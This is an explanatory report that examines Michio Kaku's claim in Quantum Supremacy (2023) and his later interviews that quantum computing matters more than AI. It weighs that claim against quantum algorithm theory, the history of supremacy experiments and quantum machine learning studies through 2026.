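# Michio Kaku's argument in Quantum Supremacy (2023) that quantum computing matters more than AI

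## Kaku's book, its publicity and the argument in outline

Michio Kaku is an American theoretical physicist and a professor at the City College of New York. He co-founded string field theory, a branch of string theory, in which every particle is a vibration of a tiny string, but most people know him from his popular science books and his many television and podcast appearances. Doubleday and Allen Lane published his *Quantum Supremacy* on 2 May 2023. The book begins with a history of computing, followed by chapters on what quantum computers might do for medicine, energy, the climate and artificial intelligence (AI).

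A quantum computer calculates with atoms, electrons or specially built circuits that obey quantum physics, while an ordinary computer uses transistors that are either on or off. Kaku expects quantum computers to replace ordinary ones. His book came out five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so interviewers also asked him about AI. In those interviews he made the claim that drew headlines, that quantum computing is the larger of the two revolutions.

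### The basic terms

A digital (or classical) computer stores and processes information as bits, each either 0 or 1. The quantum counterpart of a bit is a qubit. Kaku's usual example is an atom in a magnetic field, which can spin up or down. Until someone measures it, a qubit can be in a superposition, a state that combines both outcomes and gives each a number called an amplitude. Measuring the qubit yields one outcome at random, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

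In *End of the Age of Silicon*, the book's first chapter, Kaku describes an atom that spins up 10 percent of the time and down 90 percent. The sizes of its amplitudes are the square roots of these probabilities, about 0.32 and 0.95. A physicist who measured a thousand atoms prepared this way would find roughly a hundred up, nine hundred down and none in between.

Describing a set of qubits takes one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. The number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit, so two qubits need four, three need eight, and n need 2ⁿ. Google's Sycamore processor, with 53 qubits, needs 2⁵³, or about nine million billion. An ordinary computer would need some 72 million billion bytes of memory to store them at eight bytes each. (Kaku prints "72 billion billion", which is a thousand times too many.) Kaku has this doubling in mind when he calls quantum computers "exponentially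 more powerful", although measuring all 53 qubits yields only 53 ordinary bits.

The physicist John Preskill coined the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which a quantum computer does a task, useful or not, that no digital computer can do in a reasonable time. Google announced in 2019 that its Sycamore processor had reached that point by solving a mathematical problem in 200 seconds that, by Google's estimate, would take the fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. Quantum advantage, as this report uses the term, is harder to reach because the task must also have practical value. Kaku took his title from quantum supremacy, but most of what he promises in the book would require quantum advantage.

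A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a program built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a mass of simple calculations, and training adjusts their settings bit by bit. AI is part of Kaku's story because all of this runs on digital computers.

### What is in the book

Kaku begins his history with the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze device from around 150 to 100 BCE that divers recovered from a Greek shipwreck in 1901. Its owner could turn a crank to track the sun and moon and predict eclipses. Kaku then moves to Charles Babbage's calculating engines, Ada Lovelace's program of 1843 and the transistor. Simulation links this history, from the gears the Greeks built to imitate the heavens to the qubits physicists now want to use to imitate atoms. In a caption to a picture of the mechanism, Kaku writes that the quantum computer "may represent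 the highest stage" of the same line of development. Digital computers are nearing a limit because their transistors are approaching the size of a few atoms.

In the opening chapter, Kaku names four areas where he expects quantum computers to overtake digital ones: searching through data, optimization (finding the best mix of many factors, such as a company's costs and prices), simulation, and a merger with AI. His argument depends mostly on simulation. If a machine could calculate a chemical reaction from the behavior of its electrons, chemists could test thousands of reactions without running them in a lab. Among the benefits he lists are better batteries, new drugs, artificial photosynthesis, an explanation of Alzheimer's disease, and fertilizer made without the industrial process that now takes, by his figure, 2 percent of the world's energy. In the closing chapter, he sketches life in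 2050.

Kaku's tone varies a good deal within a few pages. He writes that quantum computers can tackle problems that digital computers could not solve "even with an infinite amount of time", but also that a workable machine for real-world problems is "still many years in the future" and that some critics suspect a wild-goose chase. Much of the enthusiasm he quotes comes from people with a stake in the business, including a vice president of IBM, the founder of the start-up PsiQuantum and a former chief executive of the quantum computing company D-Wave.

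The five-sentence passage on AI in *End of the Age of Silicon* is favorable. Kaku writes that AI learns from its mistakes and has already proved itself in industry and medicine, but that the data it needs can overwhelm a digital computer. He argues that quantum computers are good at sifting data, so a "cross-fertilization" would make both technologies more capable. A few pages later, he gives AlphaFold as an example of how the two might share the work. This AI program, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had mapped some 350,000 of them, and quantum computers would next find out how those proteins do their jobs. He adds that quantum computers could "exponentially accelerate" machine learning. He presents the two technologies as partners throughout the chapter and does not ask which matters more.

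### The interviews, 2021 to 2026

Kaku had most of the argument ready, though not the part about AI, before chatbots were in the news. In November 2021, the LSE Business Review published an interview with him, *As the golden age of silicon comes to an end* (Kaku, 2021), in which he predicted that Silicon Valley could become a rust belt as chips reach the atomic scale. He expected molecular and optical computers to follow, and "eventually" quantum ones. He stressed that Silicon Valley's collapse was not imminent, because the slightest disturbance can ruin a quantum calculation. He also warned that programmers would have to rework their software for machines that answer in probabilities, where two plus two is "most likely four".

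In March 2023 Kaku went on Fox Business to discuss whether robots would take people's jobs. He also gave the Guardian an interview about the book and appeared on episode 1980 of Joe Rogan's podcast, where he proposed using quantum computers as fact checkers for chatbots. The interview that spread furthest was with Fareed Zakaria of CNN on 13 August 2023. Kaku called chatbots "glorified tape recorders" that splice together pieces of human writing from the web and cannot tell true from false. He then divided the history of computing into three stages. In the analog stage, people calculated with sticks, stones, levers and gears. The digital stage began around the Second World War and uses zeros and ones. He said nature computes with electron waves, "and that's why we're now entering stage three", the quantum stage.

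Kaku came close to ranking the two technologies there, but the report does not quote him doing so, and he also told Zakaria that chatbots would benefit society and raise productivity. The explicit ranking appeared a day later in Fortune, where Hetzner (2023), in *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*, wrote that the advances of generative AI "are nothing compared with" what quantum computing has in store, and attributed the view to Kaku. The wording is Hetzner's, but it is a fair inference from Kaku's television remarks, which placed chatbots in the stage that was ending. Readers who know only the headline would not guess that part of his book is about combining the two technologies.

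The importance Kaku gives AI depends on whether he is recounting the history of computers or the history of industry. AI has no stage of its own in his history of computers, since it is something people do with digital machines, but it does get one in his history of industry. On stage in New York a few months after the book's publication, in StarTalk's *Quantum Computing Corral*, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that steam, electricity and the transistor had each begun an era, and that a fourth was beginning with "artificial intelligence and quantum computers". By March 2026 he had separated the two. In an episode of the podcast *Mayim Bialik's Breakdown*, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he described AI as the fourth stage, already under way, and quantum computing as a fifth whose beginnings "we can see".

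His dates have been less consistent than the scheme. He told Tyson that quantum computers were "not ready for prime time". When Tyson asked about a quantum iPhone, Kaku described an iPhone that would connect over the web to acres of quantum computers, which sounds like an ordinary phone using a new online service. Yet in Dubai in March 2024, at a security conference held by the payments company Visa, he said that the computer in your home "could become junk in five to 10 years". Goldstuck reported the speech in *The quantum leap is coming to a PC near you*, including a forecast that by 2050 people will look at digital computers as they now look at the abacus. The shorter forecast, which points to 2029 to 2034, is hard to reconcile with the iPhone he described, because people using quantum computers in distant, refrigerated halls will still need a digital device on their desks. In the same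 speech Kaku was warm about AI, which he expected to be "everywhere, and nowhere".

Kaku's most recent long interview was with the British podcaster Steven Bartlett on 21 May 2026. According to the programme's description, The Diary Of CEO's *The Truth About Aliens!* (2026), quantum computers "will soon crack every bank account". Kaku had raised the same code-breaking threat in the book, but qualified it with "in principle". The word "soon" is new, and may be the producers' rather than his. Nothing in the description suggests that he has changed his mind about whether quantum computing matters more than AI.

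Kaku's emphasis on the dangers of AI has shifted somewhat. In 2023 he told CNN that public anxiety was misguided because fear had led people to dwell on the harms. A summary of his December 2025 Fox News appearance, on the *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page of the Official Website of Dr. Michio Kaku, describes AI as a "double-edged sword", as much a threat as an opportunity. Three months later he told Bialik that the question of how far AI will go keeps him up at night, though he still thought the present alarm exaggerated. He said that robots have the intelligence of a cockroach and might reach that of a dog or cat by the end of the century. He also said that people should have an off button ready once robots become self-aware, and in the longer run should consider merging with the machines. His estimate of what AI can do has hardly changed. In 2023 he compared it to a tape recorder,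 and in the transcript from The Singju Post he describes a computer "accessing the database that you programmed into the robot".

### The argument in steps

Put together from the book and the interviews, Kaku's case runs as follows:

1. Computing has passed through an analog and a digital stage and is now entering a quantum one.
2. Quantum computers are a more powerful kind of machine than digital computers.
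3. AI is limited as long as it runs on digital computers.
4. Quantum computing is therefore a larger revolution than AI.
5. Quantum computers could also correct AI, by checking what chatbots assert.

Kaku gives the history and makes the claim about quantum computers' power in the book and in nearly every interview. He describes two limits of AI, which are easy to confuse. In the book, the problem is the volume of data, which a faster machine might plausibly relieve. On television, he said that chatbots cannot tell truth from falsehood, and it is much less obvious that speed would fix that. The claim that quantum computing matters more than AI and the idea of using quantum computers as fact checkers both come from the publicity rather than the book.

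The claim that quantum computing matters more than AI also needs more support than the rest of the argument. If quantum computers turned out to be superb at simulating molecules and mediocre at everything else, chemistry would change, perhaps enormously, while chatbots kept improving on digital hardware. Deciding which revolution was larger would require comparing their effects on the world. Dividing the history of computing into stages cannot settle the question, because a later stage is not necessarily a bigger one. The fact checker does not depend on this ranking, since it could work even if AI proved more important, provided that a quantum computer had some way of recognizing a true sentence.

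Most of the argument depends on what "more powerful" means, and Kaku has given several answers. He told Tyson on StarTalk that a computer made of atoms is in principle "infinitely more powerful" than an ordinary one, then later in the conversation put the gain at millions of times. In the book he writes of problems that digital computers can never solve. Being a million times faster and being able to do what no other machine ever could are different capabilities, and each needs its own evidence.

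## Are quantum computers a more powerful kind of machine?

In *End of the Age of Silicon*, Kaku claims that quantum computers can solve problems that digital computers never could, "even with an infinite amount of time". He says they can simultaneously analyze every path a mouse could take through a maze, while a digital computer must analyze the paths one at a time. He also claims that each added qubit doubles their power, and that in principle they could break "all known cybercodes".

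The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the most detailed reply in *Book Review*, a May 2023 blog post that goes through the opening pages line by line. Aaronson agrees that quantum computers are more powerful, but in a narrower sense than Kaku's. They can compute only what a digital computer can, but they need vastly fewer steps for certain kinds of problem. For most others, they offer a modest gain or none.

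### What an infinite amount of time would buy

A digital computer can imitate a quantum one by storing all 2ⁿ amplitudes as ordinary numbers and updating them at every step. Imitating 300 qubits this way would take more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe, but a digital computer with unlimited memory and time would always finish. Yung (2018) points out in *Quantum supremacy* that it could even manage with modest memory by adding up the contributions of all the routes a quantum calculation might take, one at a time, though this would take exponentially many steps. The difference between the two machines therefore disappears only if the digital computer has what Kaku calls an "infinite amount of time."

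Kaku uses chemistry as an example, writing that strings of 0s and 1s are "too crude" to describe the waves of electrons in a molecule. A digital computer can in fact store each amplitude to as many decimal places as a chemist wants, but a molecule can have too many of them to store.

The claim about doubling has a similar flaw. Kaku concludes that a machine with 100 qubits is 2¹⁰⁰ times as powerful as a machine with one, but each added qubit doubles only the length of the description of the machine's state. Describing the odds for 100 coins whose tosses may influence one another also takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, and that does not make the coins a powerful computer. Yung says that the huge number of states is real, but that we cannot infer from it which problems a quantum computer can solve efficiently.

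### The mouse in the maze

Suppose a maze has 1,000,000 routes and only one leads to the exit. A digital computer that tries them one by one needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Twenty qubits are enough to give every route its own label, and a quantum computer can put all the labels into an equal superposition. Each route then has an amplitude of 0.001, and the square of that, one in a million, is the probability of measuring that route. Measuring the qubits at this point therefore gives a single random route, which is no better than guessing. Kaku leaves this out, and Aaronson calls the omission "the Misconception of Misconceptions".

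In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to improve the odds. His algorithm needs a procedure the computer can run to check whether a given route reaches the exit. It also relies on interference between amplitudes, which can cancel as well as add up because, unlike probabilities, they can be negative.

Each step of the algorithm has two parts. The computer first runs the checking procedure on the whole superposition, which flips the exit's amplitude from 0.001 to −0.001 and leaves the others unchanged. This doesn't yet change the chance of measuring the exit, which is the square of its amplitude. The computer then reflects every amplitude about the average, so that a value below the average moves the same distance above it. The average is still almost 0.001, so the wrong routes hardly move, while the exit, which was 0.002 below the average, rises to 0.003. Its chance of being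 measured is now nine in a million. The next step raises the amplitude to 0.005 and the chance to 25 in a million.

| Grover steps | Chance of measuring the exit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 9 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 4% |
| 392 | 50% |
| 785 | almost 100% |
| 1,570 | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

The chance of success peaks after about π/4 × √N steps, where N is the number of routes. For a million routes, that is 785 steps. Further steps lower the chance, and after twice as many it is worse than that of a random guess.

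Going from 500,000 attempts to 785 steps is a real gain, of roughly 640 times. It is still a long way from examining all the routes at once, and theorists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if the checking procedure is all it has to go on. Nor does the gain rescue really large searches. A maze with 100 forks, each offering two ways on, has 2¹⁰⁰ routes. Grover's algorithm would need almost 900 trillion steps, or 28 years at a million steps a second. (Kaku's picture is also unfair to digital computers. In most mazes a program can mark the junctions it has already visited, as a person with a piece of chalk would, and never has to try every route.)

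### Where the large gains are

*Preface to special topic on quantum computing* (Guo and Ying, 2019) lists factoring, quantum simulation and Grover's search among the successes of quantum algorithms. Factoring and simulation allow far larger gains than search because they have a structure that a quantum computer can exploit.

In factoring, the structure is a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a period of four terms. Raising 2 to half that period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by writing out the sequence. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm puts a huge range of positions in the sequence into superposition and makes the amplitudes that do not fit the period cancel. A few measurements then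 give the period. According to the review *Biology and medicine in the landscape of quantum advantages*, this was the first quantum algorithm for a practical problem, and it threatens the RSA code that secures much of the web.

Kaku overstates how long an ordinary computer takes to factor a number N, writing that the time grows like e to the power N. Aaronson replies that Kaku has confused the number with its count of digits. For a number around one million, Kaku's formula gives a figure more than 434,000 digits long. Trying one divisor after another takes at most 1,000 divisions, the square root of a million, and codebreakers have had much better methods for decades. Kaku's error exaggerates the quantum advantage, but Shor's algorithm still beats every known digital method by a margin that grows with the length of the number.

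Quantum computers may not be able to break every code. Cryptographers have built replacements for RSA that rely on other problems, notably ones about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. According to Aaronson, researchers had tried for more than 20 years to find a quantum attack on the lattice problems and failed. Kaku dismisses such codes as "not easy to implement", but Aaronson replies that programmers have implemented them.

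Kaku also writes that the US standards agency NIST expects quantum computers to break 128-bit AES, a widely used cipher, by 2029. AES has no known repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find, so a codebreaker would have to search the 2¹²⁸ possible keys with Grover's algorithm. That would take about 14 billion billion steps, or some 460,000 years on one machine running a million steps a second.

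Simulating molecules is the most promising case and the most important to Kaku's argument. Because qubits obey quantum physics, as electrons do, a quantum computer can simulate the electrons' behavior directly. The number of qubits it needs grows in proportion to the size of the molecule, while the number of amplitudes in an exact digital calculation grows exponentially. Aaronson calls faster progress in biochemistry and superconductors "at least plausible", though "very far from guaranteed", because a quantum computer has to beat the best digital approximations and not just the brute-force calculation. He considers most of Kaku's promises about optimization and machine learning wishful thinking.

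A commenter named Vladimir raised a further difficulty in July 2026 under another of Aaronson's posts. Quantum computers are good at working out how a system changes over time, but chemists looking for a better fertilizer catalyst often want a molecule's lowest-energy state instead. No known quantum algorithm finds that state efficiently without a good first guess, and if digital methods can supply a very good one, the quantum computer may have little to add. Aaronson answered that chemists also care about reaction rates, which do involve change over time, and that people he trusts expect quantum computers to improve substantially on a rough guess. Neither could settle the question by argument, and the answer may well differ between molecules.

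### A proven limit

For many years nobody knew whether a quantum computer needs structure in a problem to get an exponential speedup, at least on yes-or-no questions. In 2009 Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis conjectured a statement about polynomials which implies that it does. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture in November 2026. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the result by counting "looks", or readings of the input, which is a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look in superposition over many positions.

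The proof shows that an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one without many more looks. After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, of degree at most 2T. By the new theorem, if such a polynomial varies appreciably from string to string, at least one bit has an appreciable influence on it, however long the string is. The ordinary computer reads that bit, finds and reads the next influential one, and continues until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer on all but a small fraction of strings. The number of looks it needs grows only as a fixed power of T, which rules out an exponential saving on typical, patternless inputs.

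PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model on digital computers, completed a proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The theorem rules out Kaku's picture of a machine that is exponentially better at every kind of problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, noted that it has no effect on Shor's algorithm, whose input is far from random, or on simulating chemistry. He was replying to a computer scientist who had announced that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential gains are possible for some search problems even on random inputs.

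No comparable proof exists for problems with structure, but researchers have found few large gains in decades of effort. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that lattice problems and NP-complete problems both appear to resist efficient quantum algorithms. Many of the scheduling and routing problems that companies would most like to solve are NP-complete.

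### From Sycamore to the machines of 2026

Kaku's main evidence that quantum computers already outperform digital ones is Google's 2019 announcement. Google's Sycamore processor ran a random sequence of operations on its 53 qubits and read out strings of bits, some of which come up slightly more often than others. To match it, a digital computer has to produce strings with the same frequencies, a task Google chose for its difficulty rather than its usefulness.

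Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do Sycamore's calculation, but researchers had cut the time to 15 hours by 2021, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024). In 2024 another group did it in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 graphics processors, less than half the time Sycamore had taken. Kaku's book came out two years after the 15-hour result, but its opening page gives the 10,000-year estimate.

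Quantum computers have since regained the lead on this kind of task. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* (July 2026), Aaronson wrote that for about two years sampling experiments had clearly beaten what any existing digital computer can easily simulate. Google and Quantinuum have run these experiments with around 100 qubits. Nobody can check the output, which remains a weakness, because checking it appears to be as hard for a digital computer as producing it. Aaronson was answering the philosopher Amit Hagar, who had argued that digital methods caught up with all but one of the flagship demonstrations within 18 months. Hagar's suspicion is reasonable given Sycamore's history, but no one has yet reproduced the 100-qubit experiments on a digital machine.

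In a December 2025 conference address, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, John Preskill reports that IBM's and Google's superconducting processors have over 100 qubits and make roughly one error in every thousand two-qubit operations. Researchers have used current machines to simulate electrons on a six-by-six grid, a simplified model of a superconductor, with more than 4,000 such operations. At that error rate, only about 2 percent of runs that long would finish without a fault, so the researchers had to compensate for errors statistically. Preskill says that a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would take billions or trillions of operations. That requires error correction, which uses many physical qubits to store one more reliable "logical" qubit. The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break the encryption now in use has fallen from 20 million to under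 one million, which is still thousands of times more than IBM's and Google's processors have.

The strongest claims so far came on 30 July 2026, in IBM's blog post *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. It describes three experiments, each of which addressed the checking problem. One, with the University of Chicago, used circuits designed to expose their own errors. In another, the software company Qedma modeled the physics of materials on up to 74 qubits. According to IBM (2026), several leading digital methods gave inconsistent answers to that problem. The third, with the company Algorithmiq, tested the steps of the computation because no digital computer could supply an answer for comparison. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reported that IBM had challenged others to prove it wrong. A public tracker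 now compares such claims with the best digital methods.

In the autumn, Starr (2026) reported that an IBM quantum computer had taken 19 seconds to complete a calculation that might take a supercomputer a century. Rojas (2026) reported that a chilled processor had used 70 logical qubits to finish in 15 minutes a calculation that would take ordinary machines years.

None of this amounts to practical advantage in the commercial sense. In announcing the Chicago experiment, IBM (2026) sets out two criteria: the computation must lie beyond leading digital methods, and there must be reason to trust the result. Neither requires that anyone need the answer. The materials simulations come closest to meeting a practical need, since physicists want to know how such systems behave. Aaronson wrote in July that commercial value "simply isn't there yet at all", and compared the field to aviation in 1906,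 when the technology had just gone from not working to working. *The Road to Useful Quantum Computers* (Proctor, Blume-Kohout and Baczewski, 2026) still describes building a useful machine as a grand challenge. Kaku said much the same in 2023, and his statement that a machine for real-world problems was "still many years in the future" has held up better than the 10,000-year figure.

### How reviewers received the book

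General reviewers mostly liked the book, while people who work on quantum computing mostly did not. Kirkus Reviews (2023) called it "informative and highly entertaining" and repeated the "infinite amount of time" claim without question. In *From Subatomic Particles to the Cosmos*, an audiobook column for the New York Times, Sebastian Modak (2023) admitted not knowing what quantum theory was a month earlier and praised Kaku's "lucid prose". Greenbaum and Gerstein (2023) reviewed the book for the journal Science in *Calculating the future*. The bookseller City Lights reproduces extracts that commend Kaku for correcting "common misconceptions about quantum computing", which is close to the opposite of Aaronson's verdict, but extracts chosen to sell a book would leave out any reservations the reviewers had.

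Unlike the other trade reviews, Publishers Weekly's review of *Quantum Supremacy* (2023) was negative, calling the book "a rare misfire for Kaku". But it still repeated as a general fact that quantum computers are "100 trillion times faster" than a supercomputer, a figure that a Chinese team had claimed for one specialized task.

Aaronson judged *Quantum Supremacy* the worst book on quantum computing he had ever encountered, and complained that Kaku never explains how a single quantum algorithm works. Peter Woit, who writes the physics blog Not Even Wrong, linked to that review as confirmation that the book was "every bit as awful as it seems". In *Guest Post*, written for the Quantum Insider, James Sanders objected more to the rhetoric than to the physics. For example, Kaku suggests using quantum computers to analyze the sentiment of text for signs of a pandemic, but Sanders points out that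 ordinary computers already process language efficiently.

The science writer Srinath Perur took a milder view in Shaastra's *Quantum hyperbole* (2023). He found the history breezy and accessible, and thought that Kaku does mention the limitations, though Kaku's excitement makes them easy to miss. Perur writes that quantum computers are only somewhat more efficient at most tasks and dramatically faster at a few. This is close to what the theory supports, except that he includes scheduling among the few, and no one has found a quantum algorithm that dramatically speeds up scheduling in general.

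## Does AI need quantum computers to advance?

Kaku argues that digital computers hold AI back for three reasons: silicon chips are running out of room to shrink, computers lack common sense, and chatbots only splice together what people have already written. He proposes combining AI with quantum computers. This could address the first problem, which is about computing power, but it is less clear why a more powerful machine would have more common sense or more original ideas.

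### The end of silicon

In *End of the Age of Silicon*, Kaku writes that the thinnest layer of a transistor is about 20 atoms across. At about five atoms, an electron's position becomes so uncertain that current leaks out, and the chip short-circuits or melts. Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling of computer power every 18 months, must therefore eventually fail. In a 2023 talk at Google, transcribed in *Michio Kaku* (2024), he said that computer power was already "stagnating", because that year's Christmas presents were not twice as powerful as the previous year's.

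Kaku is right that transistors cannot shrink forever and that progress has slowed. But AI developers depend less on any single chip than a laptop buyer does, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and engineers can divide that work among many thousands of chips. They have also found ways to get the same results with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Adding chips takes money and electricity, so this kind of growth has limits too, but it does not have to stop when transistors are five atoms across.

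Kaku did not describe AI as stagnating either. At the end of the Google talk, his host asked what the company should work on. He said people needed to be educated about AI because it was "going to dominate our life".

### Common sense and the proposed merger

Kaku argues in chapter 12 that computers lack common sense. According to *AI and Quantum Computers*, a summary of the chapter by the blogger denis256, he writes that the best computers do not know things that every four-year-old knows, such as that water is wet, that mothers are older than their daughters, and that strings can pull but cannot push. Children learn such things by touching objects and falling over, which a computer has never done.

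These examples were already dated when the book came out, because language models pick up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of such knowledge, made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Anyone who knows how containers work can tell that "it" is the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make it the suitcase. Kocijan and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that language models were scoring above 90 percent by 2019, though the researchers did not take the scores as proof of common sense. Kaku's point about physical experience still has some force for robots, but a quantum computer's calculating speed would not substitute for experience of handling objects such as strings.

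According to denis256, Kaku proposes combining AI with quantum computers because AI can learn from its mistakes, which a quantum computer cannot do by itself, and a quantum computer can supply the calculating power that AI lacks on digital hardware. The book's first chapter proposes the same combination. Slashdot's *Will Quantum Computing Supercharge AI* (2023), an excerpt from the South China Morning Post, quotes Kaku as saying that quantum computers may provide the power "to finally create an intelligent machine".

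Reviewers disagreed about this part of the book. The science writer Brian Clegg, on the Popular Science Books blog, found the section on AI "by far the most interesting" and thought it arguably made the book worth reading. He liked the idea that each technology might make up for the other's weaknesses, but complained that Kaku overstates what quantum computers can do now. Aaronson considered whether any known algorithm could deliver the promises about machine learning and optimization, and called them "almost entirely wishful thinking". Research since 2023 has mostly supported Aaronson's view, with one substantial exception from April 2026.

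### Why ordinary data are a problem

Quantum machine learning uses a quantum computer to find patterns in data. Its appeal is that a few qubits can store many numbers in their amplitudes. A medical record of about a million numbers fits into the amplitudes of 20 qubits, and an algorithm can then operate on all the numbers at once.

The first difficulty is loading the data. Photographs, sentences and blood tests are stored as ordinary numbers, and Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026) point out in *Matched but Not Better* that loading n of them into a quantum computer's amplitudes takes on the order of n operations. In the time needed to load a million numbers, a digital computer could have read them all and begun work on them. Engineers have proposed a quantum memory that would hold the data ready for use in superposition. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage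 in processing massive classical data* that the digital processors needed to keep such a memory running could often solve the original problem themselves.

Getting the answer out is just as difficult. Measuring the 20 qubits gives only 20 bits, so if the result is another million amplitudes, the computer would have to reload the data and repeat the calculation millions of times to learn all of it. A quantum algorithm can outperform a classical one only if the answer is short, such as "malignant" or "benign".

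Even then, a digital algorithm may do nearly as well. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any digital method then known. Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student at the University of Texas at Austin, try to prove that no digital algorithm could match it. In 2018 Tang instead found a digital algorithm fast enough to remove the exponential gap. The quantum algorithm required customers' ratings to be stored in a way that made them quick to load. Tang realized that storing them this way also lets a digital computer draw ratings at random, favoring the large ones. Because people's tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns, a modest sample is enough for a good recommendation. Researchers have since matched several other proposed quantum speedups with similar digital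 algorithms.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

A quantum model that is no faster than a digital one might still be useful if it were more accurate. Siraj and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on six public medical datasets, with tasks such as recognizing breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They reduced each patient's record to four numbers and gave these to two quantum models and five digital ones. One quantum model classified patients by how similar their records looked once encoded in four qubits. The other was a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, trained much like a neural network.

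The experimenters scored each model by how often it would rank a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither quantum model significantly beat any digital model on any dataset. The similarity model scored 0.006 lower on average than its closest digital counterpart, a difference too small to matter. On a national health survey, it scored 0.076 below the best digital model. Removing the operations that link the qubits made no difference, which suggests that quantum physics contributed little to the model's accuracy. When the experimenters added realistic noise and allowed 1,024 measurements for each comparison of two patients, the score fell by 0.054.

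The experiment cannot rule out an advantage for larger machines, because it used only four qubits, which have 16 amplitudes, and simulated them on a digital computer. But other comparisons have had similar results. Siraj and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 46 studies of quantum machine learning in health care. Only 16 of the studies had used quantum hardware or simulated its noise, and the review found no clear evidence of an advantage. *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data* (Cascade Quantum, 2026) found no advantage on cancer data, which is somewhat more convincing because a quantum computing company would presumably have preferred the opposite result. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models, and the quantum ones were neither more accurate overall nor faster to train.

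Some studies do report quantum advantages. In *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026), digital models matched or beat quantum ones overall on all four network-intrusion datasets, but on one of them a small part-quantum, part-digital model caught more attacks when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1 percent. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports that quantum models recognized handwritten digits more accurately than digital ones, and that the gap grew with more data. This favors Kaku's argument, but digital networks have read these digits with about 99 percent accuracy since the 1990s, which leaves little room for improvement. In *Is data-efficient learning feasible with quantum models?*, Sakhnenko, Mendl and Lorenz (2025) showed that a quantum model can learn from fewer examples, using data they had built to suit it. It is unknown whether hospitals or banks have such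 data.

Kaku's best support comes from Zhao and colleagues, including John Preskill and Google's Hartmut Neven. They found a way around the loading problem. Data arrive one sample at a time, and the quantum computer slightly adjusts its qubits for each sample, then discards the sample. Together, the adjustments approximate the operation that a quantum algorithm would have performed with the whole dataset in superposition. Randomized measurements then extract a compact model that an ordinary computer can use.

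They proved that a quantum computer working this way needs exponentially less memory than any digital computer doing the same job from the same stream of samples. For data with D features, such as the different words in a set of reviews, the number of qubits grows only as a power of the logarithm of D, while a digital computer needs memory almost proportional to D. No later discovery like Tang's can overturn this, because the proof does not assume that any particular problem is hard. In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in blood cells, the quantum method used fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits, and standard digital methods needed about a million times as many units of memory to do the same work.

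This is the first strong evidence for Kaku's claim that quantum computers are good at sifting through large amounts of data. It also complicates Sanders's objection that ordinary computers already analyze the sentiment of text efficiently, since deciding whether a film review is positive is a form of sentiment analysis. But the quantum computer saves memory rather than time, because it still has to process the samples one by one. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about half a gigabyte at eight bytes each and fit easily on a phone. The saving would matter only for datasets vastly larger than these. The theorems also cover only fairly simple statistical methods, such as drawing a straight boundary between two groups, not training a large language model.

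### Data that are already quantum

The loading problem disappears when the data come from a quantum system, such as a molecule or a new material in a laboratory. A physicist normally measures each copy of the system separately and records the result. A quantum computer could instead store two copies and measure them together, which reveals relationships that separate measurements destroy.

In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022), Huang, Broughton and colleagues proved that this can exponentially reduce the number of experiments needed for certain tasks, and demonstrated the effect on a Google processor using up to 40 qubits. More generally, according to Caltech course slides, quantum AI can learn exponentially faster than digital AI "in quantum tasks". These gains could matter a great deal to physicists, but they do little for a chatbot, which learns from text.

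### Protein folding

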